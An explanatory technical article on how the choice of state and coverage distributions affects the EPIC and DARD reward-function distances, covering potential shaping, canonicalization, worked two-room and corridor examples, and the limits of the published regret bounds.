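# How the Choice of State Distribution Affects Reward Comparison with EPIC and DARD

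## Comparing reward functions without training an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, learns from numerical rewards. A reward function scores each step the agent takes, and training moves the agent toward behaviour with a high total score. The function is easy to write down for a board game but not for most practical tasks, so engineers either write an approximation by hand or fit one to human data. They then want to know how far the result is from the reward they had in mind.

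*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to measure the difference between two reward functions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) followed with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). Both methods avoid training an agent by comparing the two functions' outputs on a sample of situations, so the result depends on the probability distribution the sample is drawn from. The user has to choose that distribution, and a poor choice can make a good learned reward look bad or hide the fault in a bad one.

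### The vocabulary, with a robot crossing a room

When a robot crosses a room to reach a door, its position is the state s, and a step in some direction is an action a. The step puts the robot in a new state s′, and the triple (s, a, s′) is called a transition. The environment's dynamics determine how likely each s′ is, given s and a. On a dry floor, a step to the left moves the robot one step left, but on a wet floor the robot may slip. Transitions with probability zero, such as one in which the robot steps left and reappears at the far wall, are called impossible transitions. A reward function R assigns a number to every transition, including impossible ones.

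A trajectory is a chain of transitions, each starting where the last one ended. Its return is the sum

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its value. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The states, actions, dynamics, starting distribution, discount factor and reward function together form a Markov decision process.

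The experiments on EPIC and DARD compare a ground-truth reward, which the experimenter treats as correct, with rewards learned by several methods. Regression fits R to numerical labels on individual transitions. Preference learning fits R to a labeller's choices between pairs of trajectory segments, so that the preferred segment tends to have the higher total reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) starts from an expert's demonstrations and trains a reward to distinguish the expert's transitions from a policy's, while training the policy to make its transitions match the expert's.

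### What goes wrong when a trained policy is the judge

The usual way to evaluate a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. This is slow because every candidate reward needs its own training run. For example, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) benchmarks systems in which a language model writes rewards for simulated robots. In most of these systems, one search trains 40 policies, each for at least a million simulated steps.

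Judging a reward by the agent trained on it can also lead an evaluator to reject a good reward or accept a bad one. Suppose the robot's reward is 1 at the door and 0 everywhere else. This reward describes the task well, but a robot that never reaches the door during training learns nothing from it, and the evaluator will blame the reward for a failure of training.

Bad rewards can also pass. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. If the agent can reach A, it goes there and the reward looks fine. If the way to A is blocked, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. Their small gridworld example shows the same problem with the goals unchanged. Two of its rewards, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. When moves can slip, the best policy for Cliff takes a different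 row, incurring a small penalty to stay away from a large one.

A learned reward can closely match the true reward in its training environment and differ from it elsewhere. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained rewards by regression on an expert's transitions in simple gridworlds. One learned reward closely matched the true reward on transitions from the training environment, even though it computed a different function. When they added a second goal block, the learned reward's outputs were badly distorted but it still produced a good policy, which they describe as getting lucky. In a further variant, the learned reward would have led the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

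Judging a learned reward by the agent trained alongside it avoids training a new agent, but it can be misleading. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze rewards learned from preferences and trained fresh agents on them from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied the original agent's total training between 1 million and 8 million steps. Longer training improved the original agent but made the fresh agents worse. They hypothesise that the preference data was concentrated on high-reward behaviour, which left the reward poorly constrained in the states where a fresh agent starts. A second experiment used two rooms joined by a doorway. Averaging five reward networks instead of using one barely changed the original agents' performance, so comparing only those agents would have suggested that the two reward models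 were about equally good. However, fresh agents trained on the average all did at least as well as the originals, while many trained on a single network did far worse.

Retraining from scratch catches some of these faults, but the result can depend on how long training runs. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), fresh policies trained on repaired rewards came close to optimal in three environments, but in one of them, a glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when training ran substantially longer than it had during the repair. The training algorithm also matters. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* deliberately uses a weaker algorithm for its simulated robot-arm tasks, because a stronger one solves several of them under almost any reasonable reward, which hides the differences between rewards.

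Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the Euclidean distance between two rewards can be misleading. It can be huge when one reward is a positive multiple of the other, although both lead to the same behaviour, and tiny between εR and −εR when ε is small, although they reward opposite behaviour. Checking a learned reward on held-out data is also unreliable, because an agent that optimises the reward will leave the region the data came from. A useful distance has to ignore exactly those differences that do not affect which policy is best.

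### Potential shaping

Multiplying a reward by a positive number is an obvious example of such a difference. A less obvious one comes from adding extra reward to guide an agent toward its goal, though this changes the task if done carelessly. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with an example in which each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then yield (3 − 1) − 1 = 1, and without discounting an agent can collect that forever. Subtracting the bonus when the agent steps back fixes the problem.

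Potential shaping is the general form of the cure. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The reason is visible when one adds up the extra reward along a trajectory of T steps:

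[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In the discounted sum, the potential of every intermediate state appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the final term γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as the trajectory gets longer. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which the robot can't affect because its starting position is set before it acts. In tasks that end, the final term may not get close to zero, so Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require the potential to be zero at terminal states.

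Suppose the robot is three steps from the door, Φ is minus the number of steps remaining, and γ = 0.9.

| What the robot does | Shaping reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the door | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 3 |
| Steps back once, then walks to the door | −0.6, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 3 |
| Never moves | 0.3, forever | 3 |

The step back and return in the second row earn 0.57 after discounting. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward. Every step around a loop can earn a positive reward, but the detour delays everything after it, which reduces the later shaping reward by exactly what the loop earned. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of all policies, not only which ones are best.

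Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other added term can make the wrong policy optimal, unless one assumes something further about the environment. This motivates the definition of equivalence that Gleave and colleagues use. Two bounded rewards R_A and R_B are equivalent if, for some λ > 0 and some bounded potential Φ,

R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every s, a and s′. Adding a constant c to all rewards is already covered, by the constant potential c/(γ − 1).

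Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies under any dynamics. If the dynamics are known and fixed, more rewards become interchangeable. For example, changing the reward of an impossible transition doesn't affect any policy's return. EPIC keeps the stricter standard of equivalence under any dynamics, while DARD partly relaxes it.

### From equivalence to a distance

A distance suited to this purpose must be zero between equivalent rewards, even when they are different functions. A metric is zero only between identical things, so the distance should be a pseudometric, which can also be zero between distinct objects. Like a metric, a pseudometric is symmetric, gives every object distance zero from itself, and obeys the triangle inequality (going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly). The triangle inequality is useful when querying the ground-truth reward takes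 a lot of time or money. One can build a stand-in within ε of the ground truth once, and then a learned reward's distance from the ground truth is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε.

Both methods measure with the Pearson distance between two random variables X and Y,

√((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is their correlation. It is 0 when they rise and fall in perfect proportion, 1 when they move in perfect opposition, and about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated. The scale is not linear in ρ: a distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. Adding a constant to X or multiplying it by a positive number changes nothing, so the Pearson distance takes care of rescaling without further work. It does not take care of shaping, which adds a different amount to different transitions.

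EPIC and DARD work in two steps. First, they canonicalize each reward by adding and subtracting certain average rewards, chosen so that any potential cancels and all shaped versions of a reward become identical. Then they compute the Pearson distance between the two canonicalized rewards over a set of transitions. Gleave and colleagues illustrate the effect with a sparse gridworld reward and a rescaled, shaped version of it, which look quite different but have an EPIC distance of 0.

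### Two different choices of distribution

EPIC's canonicalization averages over states drawn from a state distribution D_S and actions drawn from an action distribution D_A. EPIC then computes the correlation over transitions drawn from a separate coverage distribution D. For the robot, D_S might be uniform over the floor, while D might cover only the steps an expert takes to the door.

Changing D changes which transitions count in the comparison, but not their canonicalized rewards. Changing D_S or D_A can change the canonicalized rewards, even for transitions that D already covered. If two rewards are exactly equivalent, EPIC gives a distance of zero for any choice of distributions. For all other pairs, the distance can depend on D as well as on D_S and D_A. If neither D_S nor D ever includes some corner of the room, the rewards there don't affect the distance.

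Published uses of EPIC differ in how they relate D_S, D_A and the coverage distribution D. In a maze experiment, Gleave and colleagues took D_S and D_A from the states and actions that occur in D, so changing D changed all three. In their gridworld, they made D_S and D_A uniform and used the environment's dynamics to generate the next states in D. *STARC* defines EPIC with the same distribution for canonicalizing rewards and for comparing them, with s, a and s′ all independent. It notes that separate distributions break some of the theory, because the canonicalized reward may then not average zero over D. A proof that EPIC equals half the Euclidean distance between normalized rewards depends on that zero average. DARD keeps D_A and D but replaces the independent draws of next states with predictions from a model of the environment.

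In the most recent large application of EPIC, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* computed distances from machine-written rewards to each benchmark's own reward, using 128 samples for canonicalization and 1,024 transitions from a competent policy for the correlation. On the robot-arm tasks, most systems' rewards had distances of about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But smaller distances did not go with better benchmark scores. The pooled rank correlations were −0.08 on those tasks and +0.08 on a set of simulated locomotion and reaching tasks. This is probably in part because EPIC ignores shaping, which can greatly affect how fast an agent learns. The coverage distribution may also contribute. A competent policy rarely visits the states where an untrained one spends most of its time, so a reward that misleads an untrained agent in those states would hardly affect the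 distance.

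## How EPIC's averages remove shaping, and where the state distribution enters

To canonicalize a reward R, EPIC has to cancel a potential Φ without knowing what it is. Gleave and colleagues do this with averages of R itself. They draw two states S and S′ from D_S and an action A from D_A, all independently of one another, and define the canonicalized reward as

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

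The lower-case letters stand for the transition whose reward one wants, and E averages over the capital letters. The formula is easier to read with a name for the quantity that keeps appearing in it. Let

m(x) = E[R(x, A, S′)]

be the average reward for leaving state x with an action from D_A and landing in a state from D_S. If D_S is uniform over the robot's floor, m(x) is the average reward for jumping from x to a random spot in the room. Writing m̄ for the average of m over D_S, the formula becomes

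C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.

This is potential shaping with m as the potential, minus a constant, and EPIC adds it to remove unknown shaping from R. A constant also counts as shaping, so C(R) is always equivalent to R.

### Why any potential cancels

Suppose someone has shaped R with a potential Φ, giving R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The average reward for leaving x is now

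m′(x) = m(x) + γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(x).

The −Φ(x) term lets EPIC recover a state's potential, up to a constant, from rewards alone. Substituting m′ into the formula for C(R′) gives four terms, and Φ contributes to each.

| Term of C(R′) | What Φ contributes |
|---|---|
| R′(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| + γm′(s′) | −γΦ(s′) + γ²E[Φ(S′)] |
| − m′(s) | Φ(s) − γE[Φ(S′)] |
| − γm̄′ | γE[Φ(S)] − γ²E[Φ(S′)] |

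All the terms that depend on s or s′ cancel, and so do the two γ² terms. This leaves γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)], which is zero because S and S′ have the same distribution, so C(R′) = C(R).

That last step is the only place where the proof uses the shared distribution, and shaping would not affect the EPIC distance even if S and S′ had different distributions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, derive the remainder for that case. It is the same for every transition, and adding a constant does not change the Pearson distance. For the same reason, the final average in the formula, γE[R(S, A, S′)], has no effect on any EPIC distance. Gleave and colleagues drop it when they replace the averages with samples.

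The cancellation depends on drawing S′ independently of the state the robot is leaving. If EPIC drew S′ only from places the robot can reach from x, the averages would be more realistic, but E[Φ(S′)] would vary with x. The remainder would then include γ²E[Φ(S′)] for a robot leaving s′, minus γE[Φ(S′)] for a robot leaving s. This difference changes from transition to transition, so some of the shaping would stay in. EPIC therefore can't simply leave impossible transitions out of its averages.

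### What D_S and D_A decide

Averaging C(R) over the ways of leaving a state x gives m(x) + γm̄ − m(x) − γm̄ = 0, so every state has an average outgoing reward of zero under C(R). No other shaped version of R has this property. If a shaped version already averages zero in every state, the formula returns it unchanged. Since the formula returns C(R) for every shaped version of R, that version must be C(R).

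So D_S and D_A determine what "average" means in the rule that every state must average zero. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this kind of choice to gauge fixing in physics. For example, only differences in voltage affect a circuit, so an engineer picks one point and calls it zero.

Now suppose two people canonicalize the same reward with different distributions and get averages m₁ and m₂. Writing h for m₂ − m₁, their results differ by

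C₂(R) − C₁(R) = γh(s′) − h(s) − a constant.

Changing D_S or D_A only adds further shaping and a constant to the canonicalized reward, so both versions are still equivalent to R and favour the same policies.

This is why equivalent rewards stay at distance 0 under every choice of D_S and D_A. If R_B is λR_A plus shaping, then C(R_B) = λC(R_A), and the correlation is 1 as long as the canonicalized rewards vary over D. Gleave and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that replacing either reward in any pair with an equivalent one leaves the distance unchanged, so shaping can't affect the distance under any choice of D_S.

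For rewards that aren't equivalent, changing D_S can change the distance. The potential h depends on the reward, so a new D_S adds different shaping terms to C(R_A) and C(R_B), and the Pearson distance is sensitive to both. Skalse and colleagues describe canonicalization geometrically, with each reward function as a point in a space that has one dimension per transition. All the shaped versions of a reward form a flat sheet, and the sheets of different rewards are parallel. Canonicalization picks one point from each sheet, and the distance depends on the angle between the two points. Changing D_S slides the points along their sheets by different amounts, which can change the angle.

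### When the state distribution makes no difference

For many rewards D_S turns out not to matter. Keep D and D_A fixed, and suppose a reward is a sum of two parts, R = f(s, a) + g(s′). Then

m(x) = E[f(x, A)] + E[g(S′)].

D_S enters only through E[g(S′)], which is the same number for every x. Changing D_S therefore shifts C(R) by a constant, which does not affect the Pearson distance. If both rewards have this form, their EPIC distance is the same for every D_S. Potential shaping adds a function of s plus a function of s′, so it does not change whether a reward has this form.

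The simplest case is a reward that depends only on the state the robot arrives in. For such a reward, m is constant, so canonicalization only subtracts the reward's mean. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this simplification to evaluate rewards from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The paper computes the distance over uniformly distributed states in small environments, and over an expert policy's states for a simulated humanoid. For these rewards, the choice of distribution matters only because it determines which states enter the correlation.

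Some of the hand-written rewards in Gleave and colleagues' experiments also split up in this way. In PointMass, a task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin, the ingredients are a bonus near the origin, the distance from the origin, the change in that distance and a penalty on the square of the acceleration. Each reward is a sum of a function of s, a function of a and a function of s′. Apart from sampling error, neither D_S nor D_A could have affected those distances. (D_A matters only if the value of an action depends on the state in which the agent takes it.)

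The dependence on D_S comes from rewards in which s and s′ interact, meaning that the value of arriving somewhere depends on where the robot came from. A cost for long steps is an example. Let x be the robot's position along a corridor 10 metres long, and let R = −(x′ − x)². Multiplying out the square gives a cross term 2xx′, and the average becomes

m(x) = −x² + 2μx − a constant,

where μ is the mean of D_S. Moving that mean from the middle of the corridor (μ = 5) to a point near the door (μ = 9) adds 8x to the potential.

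The averages are also much larger in magnitude than the robot's real rewards. If the robot moves at most 0.1 metres per step, the penalty for a real step never exceeds 0.01. But with a uniform D_S, m(x) ranges from about −8 in the middle of the corridor to about −33 at the ends, because it averages over jumps of several metres. At γ = 0.9, the canonicalized rewards of the robot's real steps vary by more than 2 along the corridor, almost entirely because of steps it can't take.

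A learned reward is likely to have such interactions even if its target has none. Nothing constrains a neural network that takes s, a and s′ as inputs to keep the contributions of s and s′ separate, especially on transitions missing from its training data.

### An example with two rooms

A two-room example shows how far the distance can move. A robot moves between states L and R (here R is the right-hand room, not a reward), with a single action and γ = 0.9. The coverage distribution D is uniform over the four transitions. Reward A is 1 for moving from L to R and 0 otherwise. Reward B is 1 for arriving in R from either room and 0 otherwise. In A the start and end states interact, because arriving in R is rewarded only if the robot started in L.

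B depends only on s′, so its canonicalized version is B − D_S(R) for any D_S. For A, the average reward for leaving L is m(L) = D_S(R), while m(R) = 0. With D_S(R) = 0.9, the constant γm̄ is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081. The canonicalized reward is then 1 + 0 − 0.9 − 0.081 = 0.019 for the move from L to R, and 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 − 0.081 = 0.729 for the move from R to L.

| Transition | B | A | C(A), D_S(R) = 0.1 | C(A), D_S(R) = 0.5 | C(A), D_S(R) = 0.9 |
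|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L to L | 0 | 0 | −0.091 | −0.275 | −0.171 |
| L to R | 1 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.275 | 0.019 |
| R to L | 0 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.225 | 0.729 |
| R to R | 1 | 0 | −0.081 | −0.225 | −0.081 |

When D_S(R) is 0.1, C(A) looks much like A and rewards the robot for crossing to the right. When D_S(R) is 0.9, C(A) is largest for the move from R to L, which has zero reward under A, so it mostly rewards the robot for going back to where it can cross again. Both columns are legitimate versions of the same reward, but B rewards arriving in R, so it agrees with the first column and disagrees with the second.

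| D_S(R) | Correlation of C(A) and C(B) | EPIC distance, D uniform | EPIC distance, D also drawn from D_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | −0.44 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

With D fixed, the distance nearly doubles and the correlation changes sign. Two unrelated rewards would be about 0.71 apart, so in the first row A looks closer to B than an unrelated reward would, and in the last row it looks further away.

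The task is the same in every row. With one action the robot has no decision to make, but the numbers stay the same if we add a second action, make both rewards independent of the action, and keep D uniform over all the combinations. If the two actions are "stay" and "cross", the best policy for A shuttles between the rooms, while the best policy for B goes to R and stays there. The regret from following the wrong policy is the same in every row.

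The last column of the table uses Skalse and colleagues' version of EPIC, in which s and s′ in the correlation also come from D_S. In this example, that makes the distance more sensitive to D_S, because D_S now affects both the canonicalized rewards and each transition's weight.

Jenner and colleagues propose a different representative, the shaped version of a reward with the smallest weighted sum of squares, counting only transitions that the environment allows. With this representative, A and B are 0.68 apart if all four transitions are allowed and have equal weight. This method doesn't use D_S, but someone still has to choose the weights.

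### How much one wrong reward can matter

So far the rewards have been exact. Gleave and colleagues also ask how much the shaping that EPIC adds, C(R) − R, changes if the reward of a single transition is off. Their Proposition 4.3 answers this for finite sets of states and actions. Take one triple (x, u, x′) and change its reward by λ, where λ is positive. The added shaping then changes by at most

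λ(1 + γD_S(x)) D_A(u) D_S(x′),

and some transition reaches this maximum.

The bound follows from the formula with m. The altered reward has weight D_A(u)D_S(x′) in the average m(x), so m(x) rises by λD_A(u)D_S(x′). No other state's average changes. Every transition out of x loses that amount, and every transition into x gains γ times that amount. Every transition also loses γD_S(x) times that amount, because EPIC subtracts the constant γm̄, which has grown. The total change is largest for transitions from x to another state, where the two losses add up to the bound.

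This expression doesn't include the environment's dynamics. If (x, u, x′) is an impossible transition, such as the robot stepping left and reappearing at the far wall, an error in its reward still changes the expression's value for every possible step into or out of x, just as an error on a possible transition would. Gleave and colleagues chose to accept this because a transition that is impossible in training may be possible in deployment.

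*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* uses the proposition to argue that D_S and D_A should have broad support, so that no single transition carries much weight. On a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, γ = 0.9 and an error of λ = 10, uniform distributions limit the change in the added shaping to 10 × 1.009 × 0.25 × 0.01, or about 0.025. If D_S instead puts half its weight on the door and spreads the rest evenly, an error on a jump from another cell to the door can change the shaping by up to 1.26, about fifty times as much. When the sets of states and actions are finite, uniform distributions minimize the largest change in the shaping that a single error of a given size can cause.

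This is a good argument against narrow distributions, but it covers only one error at a time, and a learned reward can be wrong on all the impossible transitions at once. Nyanhongo and colleagues count fewer than 400 possible transitions on such a grid when the agent can move only to neighbouring cells. The grid has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 triples, so under uniform distributions about 99% of the weight in the averages falls on triples that never occur, even though each one has little weight. If the errors average out to the same amount for every starting state, they only add a constant to m, which does no harm. But if the average error varies from state to state, it acts as a false potential, which EPIC doesn't cancel because it is present only in the averages and not in the rewards of the real transitions.

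The advice is also harder to follow than it sounds. Wulfe and colleagues note that in practice D_S and D_A are the frequencies of states and actions in the dataset used for the comparison. If the data come from an expert who walks straight to the door, D_S will be concentrated on the states along that path.

Choosing a uniform distribution instead works well enough on a grid, but Jenner and colleagues point out that in continuous spaces, "uniform" depends on which variables describe the state. Suppose the state includes a speed between 0 and 2 metres per second. A distribution that is uniform in speed puts half its weight below 1 metre per second, while one that is uniform in kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of speed, puts only a quarter there. Both distributions cover the full range of speeds, but they can give different distances for rewards in which s and s′ interact.

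## What the regret bounds say about choosing the coverage distribution

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits regret, which is the return lost under one reward by following the policy that is optimal for the other. The strength of that limit depends on the coverage distribution D.

Let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for R_A and R_B in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Theorem 4.9 says that the regret under R_A of following π_B is at most

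16 K ‖R_A‖₂ D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R_A‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the reward. K is a number large enough that, for every transition (s, a, s′) and every time t, K·D(s, a, s′) is at least as large as the probability that either π_A or π_B, taken separately, makes that transition at time t. If either policy can make a transition that has probability zero under D, no such K exists and the theorem doesn't apply.

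The proof works with standardized rewards, meaning canonicalized rewards divided by their root-mean-square size.

1. If two variables average zero, their Pearson distance is half the root-mean-square difference between their standardized versions. The standardized rewards therefore have a root-mean-square difference of 2D_EPIC over D.
2. An average absolute difference is never larger than a root-mean-square difference, so it is at most 2D_EPIC.
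3. At each time step, π_A makes any given transition at most K times as often as D does. The expected difference between the two standardized rewards at that step is then at most 2K·D_EPIC, and the discounted sum over all steps is at most 2K·D_EPIC/(1 − γ). The same holds for π_B. Since π_B does at least as well as π_A under the second reward, it can fall behind under the first by at most twice this amount, 4K·D_EPIC/(1 − γ).
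4. Canonicalization only adds shaping, which doesn't affect regret. Undoing the standardization multiplies the regret by the size of C(R_A). C(R_A) is the sum of R_A and three averages of it, none larger than ‖R_A‖₂, so its size is at most 4‖R_A‖₂. This turns the 4 into 16.

### The bound on a 10 × 10 grid

The grid from the previous section has 100 states and 4 actions. If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100, so regret can't exceed 200 for any policy. If ‖R_A‖₂ = 1 as well, the theorem's bound is 1,600 K·D_EPIC, which is below 200 only if D_EPIC is below 1/(8K).

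| Coverage distribution | K can be as large as | Bound is informative if D_EPIC is below | Correlation this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all 40,000 triples | 40,000 | 0.000003 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Uniform over 400 possible transitions | 400 | 0.0003 | 0.9999998 |
| Uniform over 20 transitions, the only ones the two optimal policies make | 20 | 0.006 | 0.99992 |

These values of K are realistic. If the agent starts in a fixed cell and its moves always succeed, a deterministic optimal policy makes its first transition with probability 1, so K has to be the full 40,000 or 400. The distances of about 0.2 for machine-written robot-arm rewards are far above every threshold in the table.

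Some of this looseness is easy to remove. The theorem requires K to cover each time step separately, but step 3 uses only the discounted sum over time. K therefore only needs to cover the discounted frequency with which each policy makes a transition, which is just 0.01 for a first step that the agent never repeats. If D is an equal mixture of the two policies' discounted frequencies, K = 2 is enough and the threshold rises to 0.06. With a uniform D, K only falls from 400 to about 330, because an agent that walks to the door in 18 steps and then waits there makes the waiting transition with a discounted frequency of 0.83.

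### Covering plausible transitions broadly

Based on the theorem, Gleave and colleagues recommend that D cover plausible transitions broadly and leave out impossible ones. The bound is tightest when D resembles the distribution of transitions the two optimal policies produce. But finding those policies requires training agents, which EPIC is supposed to avoid, and the deployment environment may be unknown. D therefore has to cover all the transitions those policies might produce.

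Expert demonstrations meet only half of this requirement. They cover the transitions of π_A if the expert is optimal for the ground-truth reward. But π_B is optimal for the learned reward, and if that reward is faulty, π_B may visit states the expert never does. In that case K doesn't exist, so the theorem gives no guarantee when one matters most.

Leaving out impossible transitions cuts K from 40,000 to 400 on the grid. The bound improves by less than this factor of 100 because D_EPIC also depends on D. If the standardized rewards differ only on possible transitions, restricting D to those transitions makes the mean squared difference 100 times as large and D_EPIC 10 times as large. The bound therefore improves by a factor of about 10, ignoring the change in the standardization.

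Leaving out impossible transitions is also risky, because if someone moves a wall, D may not cover the transitions that become possible. A compromise is to put half of D's weight on the 400 possible transitions and spread the other half over all 40,000 triples. K is then below 800 in the original environment and at most 80,000 in any other with the same states and actions. Doubling K seems acceptable when the bound is already this loose.

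### The proof assumes a product distribution

Step 1 of the proof requires the canonicalized rewards to average zero over D. Gleave and colleagues prove this for a product distribution, in which s and s′ come from D_S and a comes from D_A, all independently. But a product distribution with broad D_S and D_A includes impossible transitions, which they advise leaving out. Their gridworld example takes next states from the dynamics, so its D isn't a product distribution and the proof as written doesn't cover it.

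This step can be repaired. Instead of dividing C(R) by its root-mean-square size, subtract its mean over D and divide by its standard deviation over D. With this version the Pearson distance is half the root-mean-square difference for any D, an identity that Gleave and colleagues themselves use when they prove the triangle inequality. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect regret, so steps 2 and 3 go through as before. The regret under R_A is then at most

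4 K σ_A D_EPIC / (1 − γ),

where σ_A is the standard deviation of C(R_A) over D.

The difficulty is now in step 4, which can fail if ‖R_A‖₂ averages over D, the distribution on which EPIC compares the rewards. The theorem doesn't specify a distribution for this norm, and D would be a natural choice. Step 4 can fail because C(R_A) contains the averages m(s) and m(s′), which include impossible transitions even if D doesn't. In the corridor example, no real step has a penalty above 0.01, so 4‖R_A‖₂ over real steps is at most 0.04. But the canonicalized rewards of those steps have a standard deviation of at least 0.7 if the robot's positions are spread evenly along the corridor.

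The theorem is false when the norm is taken over D. In one counterexample, a robot moves between two rooms, L and R, using the actions "stay" and "cross", which always work, and γ = 0.9. D is uniform over the four possible transitions, and D_S and D_A are also uniform. On possible transitions, reward A is 1 for arriving in R and −1 for arriving in L, and reward B is the opposite. On impossible transitions, both rewards are 1,000 if the robot starts in L and 0 if it starts in R.

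The shared averages dominate the canonicalized rewards, so the EPIC distance is only 0.002. Yet the best policy for B is the worst policy for A, with a regret of 20, the maximum possible here. K is 4 and ‖R_A‖₂ over D is 1, so the theorem's formula gives 1.4. If the norm instead covers all eight triples, ‖R_A‖₂ is about 500 and the formula gives roughly 700. The repaired formula with σ_A gives about 120. The last two values are valid bounds, but they are uninformative because the regret can't exceed 20.

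A non-product D can keep K small, but the bound still depends on how large R_A is on transitions that never happen. If R_A stays between −M and M on every triple, including the impossible ones, then σ_A is at most (2 + γ)M and the regret is at most 12 K M D_EPIC/(1 − γ). The grid numbers barely change, with a threshold of 0.0004 for K = 400. An evaluator can also estimate σ_A directly from the sample used to compute the correlation. R_A is usually the ground-truth reward, since regret matters under that reward, and a hand-written ground truth is at least easy to check for extreme values.

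### Continuous states and actions

In a continuous space, K may not exist even if D covers all of it. For example, if a robot always takes the same straight path across a floor, a distribution spread over the whole floor gives that path probability zero. Any change to the rewards along the path would leave the EPIC distance the same, but could change the regret.

Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that both rewards are Lipschitz: for some constant L, the rewards of two transitions never differ by more than L times the distance between the transitions. A large disagreement on the line then implies a disagreement in the surrounding area, where D does have weight. Their Theorem A.16 bounds the regret by

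16 ‖R_A‖₂ [ α D_EPIC / (1 − γ) + L Σₜ γᵗ B_α(t) ],

for any α of at least 1. The term B_α(t) measures how far the policies' transitions at time t are from D, taking the larger value of the two policies. It uses a relaxed form of the Wasserstein distance. The ordinary Wasserstein distance treats probability as sand and asks how far, on average, one has to carry it to turn one distribution into another. The relaxed version allows each place to receive up to α times as much sand as D has there. If αD already covers the policy's distribution, no sand has to move and B_α(t) is zero, so α does the job of K.

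Otherwise, a larger α reduces the distance the sand has to move but increases the EPIC term. Suppose the robot starts in the middle of the 10-metre corridor, D is uniform along it, and only position counts. With α = 1, the sand at the starting point has to spread over the whole corridor, moving an average of 2.5 metres. With α = 100, it has to cover only 10 centimetres, moving an average of 2.5 centimetres, but the EPIC term is 100 times as large.

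The theorem defines the constant L for the original rewards, but its proof applies the Lipschitz argument to the standardized ones, so L needs a correction. With the original L, the bound doesn't scale correctly. Dividing both rewards by 1,000 divides the regret by 1,000 but the second term by a million, because L and ‖R_A‖₂ each shrink by 1,000. Averaging a reward over some of its inputs doesn't make it steeper, so C(R) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2L, and the standardized reward has one of at most 2L divided by the size of C(R). The bound needs the larger of the two rewards' values for this last quantity. That value can be very large if one reward is almost entirely shaping, because canonicalization then leaves little. The theorem also inherits the assumption of a product distribution.

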